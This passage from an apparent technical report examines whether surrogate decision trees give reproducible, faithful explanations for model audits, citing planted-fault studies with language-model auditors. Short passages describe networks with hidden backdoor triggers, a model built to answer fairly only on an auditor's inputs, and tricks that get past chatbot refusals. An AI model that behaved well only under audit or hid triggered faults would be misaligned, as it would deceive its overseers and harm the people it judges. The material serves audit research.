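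where $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(\epsilon)$ is the set of models within $\epsilon$ of the best on dataset $S$. Changing $K$ records can raise a model's error rate by at most $K/n$, and can lower the best error rate by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore grows by at most $2K/n$.

The same argument applies to surrogate trees if the changed records are the inputs on which the retrained model's output differs. If an update changes 1% of the lender's decisions, a tree that was within one percentage point of the best fidelity is still within three percentage points. An auditor who can query both versions can measure the share of changed decisions by running both on the same inputs.

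Hsu and colleagues also altered records in four datasets and recomputed the sets of good trees with the wider tolerance. Changing 2% of the records left the sets nearly identical, and changing 6% left more than 80% of the trees in place. The theorem guarantees that every old tree stays within the wider tolerance, so these figures don't show how many would stay within the original one. At 6%, the wider tolerance adds 12 percentage points, which would let in some poor trees.

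Contrary to their suggestion, this stability isn't enough to make an institution's choice among good models reproducible, because a stable pool doesn't determine which tree someone will pick. In the original loan example, the income question beats the job question by 80 matches to 79. If an update reverses the decision for one applicant whom only the income question had matched, the scores become 79 and 80. Both trees are still in the pool, but the one with the highest fidelity now gives a different reason.

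A companion theorem covers changes in who applies, assuming that the relation between features and answers stays the same. For a surrogate tree, this means that the audited model stays the same while the applicants change. The theorem guarantees that trees within one percentage point of the best stay within two, but only for very small shifts. It would cover a change from 50% to about 50.5% in the share of applicants with some yes/no attribute, if nothing else about them changed.

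## Does a reproducible tree reveal the faults an audit looks for?

A surrogate tree can come out the same on every refit, match the model closely, and still leave out the behaviour that would worry an auditor most. Suppose the lender's model refuses every applicant who is over 65, widowed and renting, even though nothing else in their applications would lead to a refusal. These people make up 0.5% of applicants, so a tree with no rule for them loses at most half a percentage point of fidelity. If the tree's fidelity is 93%, it disagrees with the model on 7,000 of 100,000 inputs, and an auditor would have to read through all of those mismatches to find the 500 that come from this fault.

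### Why a greedy tree passes over a rare fault

Suppose the tree has already separated out 50,000 applicants with good incomes. The model refuses 3,000 of them, 2,500 because of recent missed payments and 500 because of the fault. A question about missed payments isolates the 2,500 and lowers the group's Gini index by 0.093. If a fifth of the group is over 65, and missed payments are equally common at all ages, a question about age lowers it by 0.0008. The greedy algorithm therefore chooses the question about missed payments, which lowers the index about 116 times as much.

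The split on age scores so poorly because the fault depends on three conditions together. The model still approves about 90% of the 10,000 applicants over 65, so a leaf for that group would predict approval, just as before the split. Fidelity doesn't improve until the tree also splits on widowhood and renting, and a tree limited to four or five levels may reach that limit first.

The tree is also stable because the missed-payments question leads the alternatives by a wide margin. A statistical test would accept the question after few queries, and almost every refit would choose it again. With more queries, the auditor would be even more likely to get a tree that omits the fault.

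*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result from a test with a known fault. Liu and Yang trained a small neural network on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They altered the training records so that many deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, went unrecorded. The network learned to underestimate these patients' risk, so that a true risk of 50% would be predicted as 17%.

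They then wrote two scripts to look for the problem using only the network's predictions. Both fitted an additive formula to the predictions and searched the residuals for unusual groups. One used a three-level regression tree, which missed the women farmers and instead picked out patients with extreme values of a laboratory test. The other tried every combination of up to three yes/no conditions, with an optional age limit. It found the women farmers in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70.

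The tree failed even though the artificial inputs made the group more common. Each yes/no attribute was "yes" with probability one half, so women farmers over 65 would have made up about 9% of the inputs if ages were evenly spread. Each leaf also had to hold at least 1% of inputs, so a fault affecting 0.5% could not have had its own leaf. This is a direct example of a greedy tree missing a fault that another search found with the same access, though it covers only one network, and the researchers designed the exhaustive search knowing what kind of group they had planted.

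### Fidelity for different groups

Average fidelity can also hide a poor match for a whole group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets. They fitted two kinds of global surrogate, an additive model and a small decision tree, and compared how often each agreed with the audited model in different groups. These are the results when the audited model was a neural network, in percentage points:

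| Task | Groups compared | Additive model: worst group below average | Tree: worst group below average | Tree: mean difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| High income | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The often-quoted gap of 13.5 points is for an additive model, although the tree's gap was nearly as large. Both come from the bar exam data, whose test set had about 2,000 students in five groups, so the figures for the smallest groups are probably noisy. The other gaps were much smaller. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and weighting the groups equally in the tree's training data did not reliably help.

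Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that matters for discrimination audits. Suppose an auditor uses the tree to estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups. With $T$ for the tree and $f$ for the model,

$$\text{gap}(T) - \text{gap}(f) = \bar{e}_1 - \bar{e}_0$$

where $\bar{e}_1$ and $\bar{e}_0$ are the averages of $T(x) - f(x)$ in the two groups, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The direction of the tree's errors therefore matters as well as their number. Say the lender's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women. A tree could match it on 90% of each group and still approve 60% of both, if it wrongly refused a tenth of the men and wrongly approved a tenth of the women. There would be no difference in fidelity between the groups, but the tree would conceal a 20-point difference in how the model treats them.

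Later measurements mostly concern local linear surrogates. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested LIME on simulated data with two groups. The difference in fidelity between the groups reached 27.6 points when a feature's relationship to the outcome differed greatly between them and the network wasn't given each person's group. It was 5.9 points when the network was given the group. On real income data, the difference between men and women was 4.6 to 7.8 points. Balagopalan and colleagues had found a difference of 20.6 points for LIME and a neural network on the same dataset, so the size of the difference evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

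Fidelity can also fall in groups that no one thinks of as protected. In a test on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh found that a linear surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 overall but 0.289 at the low end of the income range. These later figures don't measure the gaps for a tree, but they are a good reason not to assume that those gaps are small.

### Rules that apply to almost nobody

An auditor without the training data has to invent inputs, and poorly chosen inputs can fill the tree with misleading rules. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) give an example with a network that predicts whether credit card clients in Taiwan will default. They drew 10,000 artificial clients from randomly chosen distributions and fitted an ordinary decision tree to the network's predictions for them.

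The tree matched the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients but only 25.3% of the real ones. Its first split was on whether one past monthly payment was larger than 373,000, and it predicted no default for everyone above that amount. Only six of the 30,000 real clients were above it, and the tree predicted default for nearly everyone else.

That is much worse than using no questions at all. Since the tree predicted default for all but seven real clients, the network must have predicted no default for roughly three quarters of them, and a "tree" that always predicted no default would have matched it about 75% of the time. (The researchers' own method, which produces a tree directly from the network's weights, reached 75.8%, so it was barely better than that.)

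This example is worse than average. Over ten repeats on this dataset, trees fitted to the same kind of artificial data averaged 69.2% fidelity on real clients, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Drawing more than 10,000 inputs did not improve fidelity. A larger sample reduces the random variation between refits, but it describes the same unrealistic clients, so an auditor could keep reproducing a rule like this one. As Marton and colleagues point out, someone without real data can't calculate the 25.3% and would see only the 82.7%.

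Realistic inputs are the obvious remedy, but they make rare faults harder to find. In the lender's case, a realistic sample of 10,000 applicants would include only about 50 elderly widowed tenants. An auditor can make such people more common in the pseudo-sample, as Liu and Yang did with women farmers, but the tree's fidelity on that sample is then a poor guide to its fidelity on real applicants.

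### Planting faults and looking for them

In November 2026, Liu and Yang published a blinded test of whether an auditor can find faults in the 32 stroke models mentioned earlier using only queries. They first trained eight models on records from 11,749 patients in the International Stroke Trial, one for each combination of four model types and two six-month outcomes (death, and death or dependency). The types were logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and explainable boosting machines, which add up separate curves for each feature and a few pairs of features.

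They then made three flawed copies of each model. In one, they lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup defined by two or three conditions, such as women with a certain type of visual loss. In another, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor. In the third, they added a sudden step in risk above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a predicted risk $p$, by 1. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a 50% risk into 27%.

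The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws. It could write code and query each audited model for predictions, but could not see inside it. The researchers asked it for a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. A program scored the answers by rules the researchers had set before the first run.

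#### What Astra found

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so 23 of 24 flaws is a more accurate count. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, which accounts for this agreement, is 80% to 99%.

The flaw it missed reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This changed the predictions for 18% of patients, but by only 0.58 in log-odds on average. It did find the reversed effect of being unconscious, which affected about 1% of patients but changed their log-odds by 3.85, enough to turn a predicted risk of 90% into 16%. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but for an auditor who probes a model directly, the size of a fault may matter more than how many people it affects. Fitting a tree for fidelity gives more weight to the number of people affected, because every mismatch counts the same however much the risk changes.

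A script written by the researchers found all 24 flaws. It had large advantages because they built it around the three types of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and search method, although its prompt named the three types. The study therefore doesn't show how well Astra would detect an unexpected kind of fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, suggest that this is a serious gap. They tested three other types of explanation on models that relied on misleading signals in the training data. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what signal to look for.

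#### Too many problems

Astra also reported a great many other problems. The program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% failed. To pass, a reported step or subgroup generally had to change the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25, while a reported reversal had to show up in the factor's average effect. The researchers looked at the failures again afterwards:

| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
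|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were real but small, and nearly all of those were steps in the models' predictions. Boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which predict in steps by design, drew by far the most reports.

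In 68 of the 69 runs where Astra found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of them. An auditor who trusted the top item would have done well with the flawed models but raised false alarms about most of the clean ones.

#### What this means for trees

Astra's surrogates were long additive formulas, not trees. They had a median of 128 terms, some of them products of two features, and a mean R² of 0.976. Astra listed the problems separately from the formula, so the study doesn't show that a person could have found them by reading the surrogate.

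The human analyst's surrogate suggests that a surrogate can fit a model well without revealing the model's faults. It included only two interactions between features, and neither matched any of the eight planted subgroups, so it could represent those flaws only by slightly shifting the separate effects of the features involved. Its R² still averaged 0.959 and was at least 0.904 for every model. A small tree could also fit well and still miss a subgroup, though it can represent a combination of conditions if the algorithm chooses them.

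The study shows that queries can be enough to expose faults of this size in models with 25 inputs. Access to the weights added very little. For the two clean neural networks, Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. In the earlier study by Liu and Yang, Astra found the women farmers in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three without. An auditor whose tree misses a fault in small networks like these can't blame the miss on having only query access.

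### A rule to test, or proof that nothing is wrong

Astra's long list of problems was still useful because a program could test each item on the model. An auditor can test the splits in a surrogate tree the same way. If a tree splits on widowhood, the auditor can query the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in that respect. If the answers differ, the auditor has shown that the model responds to widowhood, even if the split disappears from the next tree. Instability does little harm in this use, and it may even help by giving the auditor more rules to test.

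The tree can also describe faults that the auditor has already found by other means. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) fits trees to cases where changing a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, changes the decision. This avoids the problem of the rare fault, because the trees are fitted to separate discriminatory cases from the rest rather than to match every decision. The rules may still be hard to summarise. In one experiment the trees produced 95 rules, and the best rule covered only 301 of 2,235 discriminatory cases.

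A rule confirmed on the model may not hold in the world. Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. They argue that researchers should use such explanations to propose hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means.

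It is much harder to use a tree as evidence that a fault is absent. The tree's fidelity limits how many applicants a fault it doesn't show can affect. If the tree matches the model on 99% of realistic inputs, the two disagree on about 1% of applicants. For a lender with 200,000 applicants a year, the model could still refuse about 2,000 people whom the tree would approve.

The difficulty remains even with a more capable auditor. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted faults in small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the networks' weights without running any code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It cleared two of the five healthy networks unprompted, and a third only tentatively, when the researchers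 forced it to answer. It wrongly flagged the fourth and reached no verdict on the fifth.

Three of the flawed networks had a hidden trigger that made them approve certain requests when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude found the trigger in only one of the three when it could make up to 150 queries but could not see the weights. About 0.25% of requests in the researchers' evenly spread test data would fall in that range, so 150 random requests would all miss it about 69% of the time.

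An owner might also design a model to behave well under audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues from this that no explanation method based only on queries can certify a model as fair. The proof uses a model that treats real applicants unfairly but gives fair answers to the auditor's inputs. Such a model must be able to tell the auditor's inputs from real applicants, a condition the survey doesn't emphasise. A pseudo-sample makes them easier to tell apart, because artificial applicants can have combinations of features that no real applicant has.

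To prove that a fault is absent, an auditor would need a tree that matches the model on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry note that a computer can quickly check whether two trees are equivalent, but that checking a tree against an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An auditor with access to the ensemble's internals might still manage this check for a small model. An auditor who can only send queries would have to try every distinguishable input, and just 25 yes/no features allow more than 33 million.

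## Does any of this carry over to language models and other large networks?

An auditor may want a tree that shows which requests a chatbot refuses and why, but a chatbot meets hardly any of the conditions that the split tests and enumeration algorithms require. They need a fixed list of readable features, an agreed population of inputs, independent queries that take little compute, a single class or number as the answer, and a tree small enough to read. The lender's form, which every applicant fills in, meets most of these conditions. Chatbot users can type anything, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of only 20 tokens.

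### Someone has to choose the questions

A tree could split on whether a message contains a particular word, but "kill" appears both in threats and in ordinary questions about computer processes. The auditor will probably prefer to split on concepts, such as whether the message is a request for practical instructions or is about a work of fiction. The auditor then needs a list of concepts and a way to label every message with them, which often means using another language model.

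Labelling errors can lead the test to select the wrong explanation. Suppose the chatbot refuses exactly those messages that seek practical help with violence, and the labeller gets this concept wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that the labeller never mislabels the easier concept "mentions a weapon", and that this concept matches the chatbot's refusals on 96% of messages. The tree that splits on weapons then has 96% fidelity, and the tree that splits on the true reason has 95%. The whole-tree test would need fewer than 5,000 messages to select the weapon tree. More messages would only make this wrong answer more reproducible, because the labeller makes the same kind of error in every sample.

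Two auditors with different concept lists could each get a perfectly stable tree, even if the two trees had no questions in common. Enumeration wouldn't reveal the conflict, since each auditor's surrogate Rashomon set contains only trees built from that auditor's concepts.

A longer list of concepts leaves out less but gives the tree more competing questions to choose from. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A tree with three levels of questions could use them in about 4 × 10³¹ ways, compared with 22 billion for 30 features. Many concepts in a list that long will nearly coincide, so near ties between possible questions should be common.

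### Which messages, and which answers?

A bank can use last year's applicants as its population, and a chatbot's owner could use last month's messages, but chatbot users change what they type when they discover what works. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that any simplified explanation that is systematically wrong in some region will fail if enough of the inputs move there. For example, a tree might be wrong about 1% of the messages a chatbot receives, all of which use one trick to get past its refusals. If that trick spreads from 1% to 21% of messages, fidelity drops from 99% to 79%, even though neither the tree nor the chatbot has changed.

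Artificial inputs are also harder to make. Adding a little noise to an income gives another plausible income, while changing random letters in a message gives gibberish. An analyst can ask a language model to write variations of real messages, but variations of the same message aren't independent. If each original has $m$ variations, and their contributions to a split's score have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ messages are worth only

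$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 5,000 originals, 100 variations of each and a correlation of 0.5, half a million messages are worth about 9,900. A split test that treated them all as independent would stop far too early.

The chatbot's answer is text as well, so a person or a program has to judge whether it counts as a refusal. An answer that declines the request and then partly fulfils it could be labelled either way. A tree fitted to these labels describes both the chatbot and the judge, so changing the judge can change the tree.

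A language model may also answer the same query differently each time. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this happens even when the input and settings are identical. If a chatbot refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, two runs give the same verdict only 58% of the time, and a tree can match at most 70% of the verdicts on average. This variation adds label noise, which is absent when the audited model is deterministic, and it probably enlarges the surrogate Rashomon set. The auditor can average over repeated queries, or use the model's probability of refusing if the owner reveals it.

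### The cost of millions of queries

Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 queries for each split on their real datasets. A full tree with three levels of splits has seven splits, so it could take up to 3.5 million queries. At 1,000 tokens per query, that is 3.5 billion tokens, which would cost $7,000 at $2 per million. At ten queries a second, the job would take about four days.

A regulator could afford that once, but measuring reproducibility with 100 refits, as Zhou and colleagues did, would cost $700,000 and take more than a year at the same speed. Repeating each query ten times to average out the chatbot's randomness would multiply both figures by ten. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can use many times 1,000 tokens per query.

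The analyst can use fewer messages by reusing the same answers at every level of the tree. If each split divides the messages evenly, 2 million are enough to give all seven splits the 500,000 they need. Uneven splits require more. Getting 500,000 messages to a branch that receives 1% of them would take 50 million, unless the analyst can write messages specifically for that branch.

Enumerating good trees carries over better than the split-by-split tests, because it needs no more queries once the auditor has a table of concept labels and answers. PRAXIS, the fast approximate algorithm, has handled a table with 472 yes/no features, so the auditor could list many of the good trees for a chatbot, given one list of concepts and one sample of messages.

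### Trees that copy a controller

Neural networks that control machines or play games, called policies, are an intermediate case. Their inputs may be a handful of positions and speeds, and their outputs a choice among a few actions. But a policy's actions determine its next inputs. If a tree acts in the policy's place, one small mistake can lead to situations that never arose when the network was in control, so the tree has no training data for them.

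*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER. VIPER first fits a tree to games played by the network. It then plays games using the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state reached, adds those states and actions to the data, and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

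VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. The weight of state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the controller takes action $a$ first and the network then takes over. A state where every action leads to the same reward gets no weight. Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an invented task in which one policy disagrees with the best policy in a single state and earns nothing. Another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. An auditor who chose between the two by fidelity would pick the useless one.

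The method produced good players, though the trees for harder tasks were large. Half of a tree's nodes, roughly, are questions and the rest are leaves:

| Task | Questions in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 384 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

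Without the weighting, a tree needed almost 4,000 questions to get a perfect score at Atari Pong. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that people can trace any decision through a deep VIPER tree but can't carry out the whole computation.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, and mostly meant them to replace the networks. An auditor who instead uses such a tree as evidence about the network can be misled, as their check of simplified Pong shows. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The network didn't have this fault, though it might have had others that nobody could check for. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question and then proved that it never lost, but that proof doesn't apply to the network.

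The Atari tree also takes a short list of positions and speeds as input, whereas the network it copies takes the pixels on the screen. The tree can therefore predict the network's moves without showing which parts of the picture the network uses.

Recent work confirms that fidelity depends heavily on the features. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their drone trees the raw observations, fidelity was only 78.2%. It rose to 97.9% with 50 features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. Across five random seeds, the trees used between 32 and 38 of these features, but we can't tell from those counts whether they made the same splits.

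Surrogate trees still perform poorly on more complex movement tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned 56% of the network's reward on one simulated running task and 46% on another. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to settings with few input dimensions.

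Small trees are possible when the task is simple enough. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) used trees with between 3 and 31 questions. It also reports a familiar instability, in which a change near the top of the tree can significantly alter the decisions below when the algorithm trains all the questions together. Growing the tree step by step removed this training problem, but that doesn't show that a second tree would contain the same questions.

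### Surrogates for language models

Chen and colleagues have the audited model choose the concepts. Their method, LAMP, works on one text at a time. The language model classifies the text, gives a probability, and lists the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. The analyst repeats the request several times and has the model merge the results into five factors. The analyst then changes the weights slightly at random, sends them back with the same text, and asks for a new probability. A linear formula fitted to these results estimates how strongly each factor moves the probability.

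One of the tests used prompts that sound harmful but aren't, which matters for audits because safety training can make models refuse such prompts. Chen and colleagues tested four older models, and the formulas explained 21% to 38% of the variation in the probabilities, depending on the model. Across all three tasks in this test, the range was 16% to 42%. They attribute the low figures partly to texts about which the model was nearly certain, because these leave little variation to explain.

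They also compared the direction of each factor's effect with what evaluators expected. On the harmless prompts, agreement scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.78. If the score is the share of matches, random guessing would score about 0.5.

In LAMP, the auditor tells the model different weights but keeps the text the same. A strong effect may therefore show only that the model follows instructions about weights. Chen and colleagues addressed this by having a language model rewrite the texts to reflect different weights. The formulas generally predicted the new probabilities better than a constant guess did, which supports a limited predictive claim. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the factors caused the original answer. Another round of questions might also produce five different factors, giving the auditor two formulas with no terms in common.

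Li's system comes closer to a Rashomon set of explanations, but it explains patterns in data, such as why customers leave a company, rather than a model. One language-model agent writes the explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions based on the errors. This produces a set of explanations that are about equally useful for prediction. Li counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, whereas an auditor wants to know how the model makes its decisions. The system also combines the set into one final explanation, so a reader could miss the disagreements within it.

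McCormick (2026) warns about this kind of merging in science in *Position* and calls it "narrative collapse". A language model can turn many incompatible explanations of the same evidence into one fluent story, or into a list of factors that hides which ones contradict each other. An auditor who asked a language model to summarise a hundred rival trees would run the same risk.

No published work seems to test whether surrogate trees for a language model's refusals are reproducible. *ConceptTree* (2026) fits a tree to learned concepts, but the tree itself chooses a robot's next action, so it isn't a surrogate. J-Miner does explain fine-tuned language models, using variables taken from inside the models. This avoids labelling the text, but the auditor has to work out what each variable means.

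### What a few retrainings can show

An algorithm can list the good surrogate trees for a chatbot, but not the other chatbots its owner could have trained. A network's weights can vary continuously, so there is no finite list to search. Even the networks that behave identically are too numerous to list, because there are about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to reorder the units in a layer of 1,000, along with their connections, without changing the network's behaviour. The tree algorithms save time by abandoning bad partial trees early, but a network can't be judged in parts this way because a change to almost any weight can affect any answer.

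The alternative is to retrain the model a few times and compare the explanations. A single retrained copy with a different explanation proves that the original explanation isn't unique. But if five retrained copies all give the same explanation as the original, up to 45% of training runs could still give a different one (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 copies that all agree, which isn't feasible for a leading language model. The calculation also covers only the owner's usual training method, which may never produce some equally good models.

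Retraining is feasible for small policies. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy the best possible driver of a simulated taxi, which had to finish five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker to compare the networks' complete behaviour on the task. Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

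Gross and colleagues ranked ten input features by their influence on each of the 82 networks. Only 21 seem to have shared their full ranking with any other network. This sounds worse than it is, because the same four features came top for all 21. But the networks' internal differences mattered when the researchers took five of them and asked for more jobs. These are the chances of finishing:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
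|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

All five networks would produce the same data for a surrogate tree fitted to the five-job task, so retraining the network wouldn't change the tree. But an auditor still couldn't use the tree to predict which taxis would get stranded during a seventh job.

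### Does looking inside settle the matter?

If several explanations fit a network's inputs and outputs, an auditor with access to its internals might hope to find the correct one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by working out which algorithm the network runs and which parts run it. They call a part that does a particular job a circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answer is unique, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and then that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

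The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answer without the rest of the network. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. On average, each circuit had about 536 different interpretations as an arrangement of logic gates, all consistent with its internal activity.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might run. They used a stricter test this time, changing the network's internal values and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 successful matches.

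Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a redundant connection, but that can't explain why two different algorithms passed. This network wasn't unusual. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of various sizes, none had exactly one interpretation by the first approach, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000.

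These are toy networks, and language models could behave differently. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because fewer units were idle. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might shrink in large models, but argue that anyone who believes it does should demonstrate it.

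#### Do the same features turn up again?

Work on large models usually starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers then try to name the features, for example by reading the texts that activate them. Two autoencoders trained on the same fixed model learn different features, much as two surrogate trees fitted to the same model differ.

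*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, the autoencoders shared 30% of their features. The shared features tended to have similar meanings in both autoencoders, and the rest had no close counterpart. Smaller autoencoders shared more of their features, similar to how shallow trees are more stable than deep ones.

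The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. A common rule, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses, treats each feature as a direction and counts two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7, or within about 45 degrees. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, which requires both what activates the feature and what the feature contributes to match.

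Recurrence also varies a lot between models and layers. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings, including two image models, and tested whether they carried over to four other autoencoders. In the three settings, 8%, 33% and 58% of the features carried over to all four. On most autoencoders, these recurring features accounted for more of the network's activity than random sets of the same size. This gives an auditor some reason to trust recurring features more, although they could still be one of several good descriptions.

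All of this concerns new autoencoders for an unchanged network. It doesn't show whether a retrained language model would develop the same features.

### Building the explanation into the model

Madsen and colleagues accept that explanations added after training can be right, but argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. They also argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The second argument is weaker for an auditor who only needs to assess the model in use.

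Their alternative is a language model called Steerling-8B, which has to pass its predictions through a list of concepts chosen before training. For each possible next token $y$, the model's score is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. An auditor can read the contributions directly and doesn't need to fit a surrogate. Removing a concept changes the score by a known amount.

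Because the concept library is fixed, every retrained version uses the same concepts, and an auditor can compare versions term by term. Two versions may still give a concept different weights, and Madsen and colleagues say that different runs produce different parameters. A different concept library would also have produced different explanations.

The concepts' names can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that has also absorbed information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically exact, but an auditor looking for sex discrimination might overlook it. The model also uses up to 128 unnamed concepts at a time, alongside up to 32 named ones. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

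Steerling-8B reportedly comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After training to follow instructions, it was further behind the better models, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks compared with 51.7% for OLMo 2 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, though it beat Llama 2 7B at 27.9%. Only the developer can build a model this way, and an auditor usually has to examine the model the developer chose.

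### Where the methods still work

Whether the method carries over depends more on the network's task than on its size. If an insurer uses a large language model to approve or refuse claims from a form with 20 fixed fields, the auditor has a list of features, past claims to sample from and a yes/no answer. Separating the lender's income and job trees took at most about 22,000 queries. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 22 million tokens, or $44 at the price assumed earlier. The auditor would still have to check that the model gives the same answer when given the same form twice. A free-text box on the form would bring back the problem of choosing concepts.

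The distinction between reproducibility and uniqueness applies to any kind of explanation, including those from inside a network. Autoencoder features are often not reproducible, because a new random start produces a different list. The XOR circuits are reproducible, since anyone who repeats the exhaustive search on the same network will find the same 85, but they are not unique, and repeating the search won't help an auditor choose which of the 85 to report.

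## What should an auditor report in place of a single tree?

If many trees match the lender's model about equally well, the auditor can report how often each one appears, where they agree, and which of the patterns they show also appear when the model is tested directly. The extra work, compared with printing one tree, is mostly computing time.

### A reporting procedure

Researchers have tested most of the methods below separately, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

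1. Before fitting anything, write down the input distribution, the features and their cut-offs, the largest tree allowed, and how close in fidelity a rival has to be to count. Each of these choices can change the question at the root, so an auditor who made them after seeing the results could end up choosing the explanation as well.
2. Fit the tree at least 100 times, with a new pseudo-sample each time, and report the share of refits that gave each structure. If one structure appears in 86 of 100 refits, its true share is probably between 78% and 91%. Report the same share for any single split that the audit relies on, because a split on race at the fourth level may come and go while the top of the tree stays the same.
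3. Mark every split where the algorithm reached its sample cap without a clear winner, and give the number of real records behind the split. Otherwise a reader can't tell a well-tested question from a near tie, or from one that rests on noisy copies of 28 patients.
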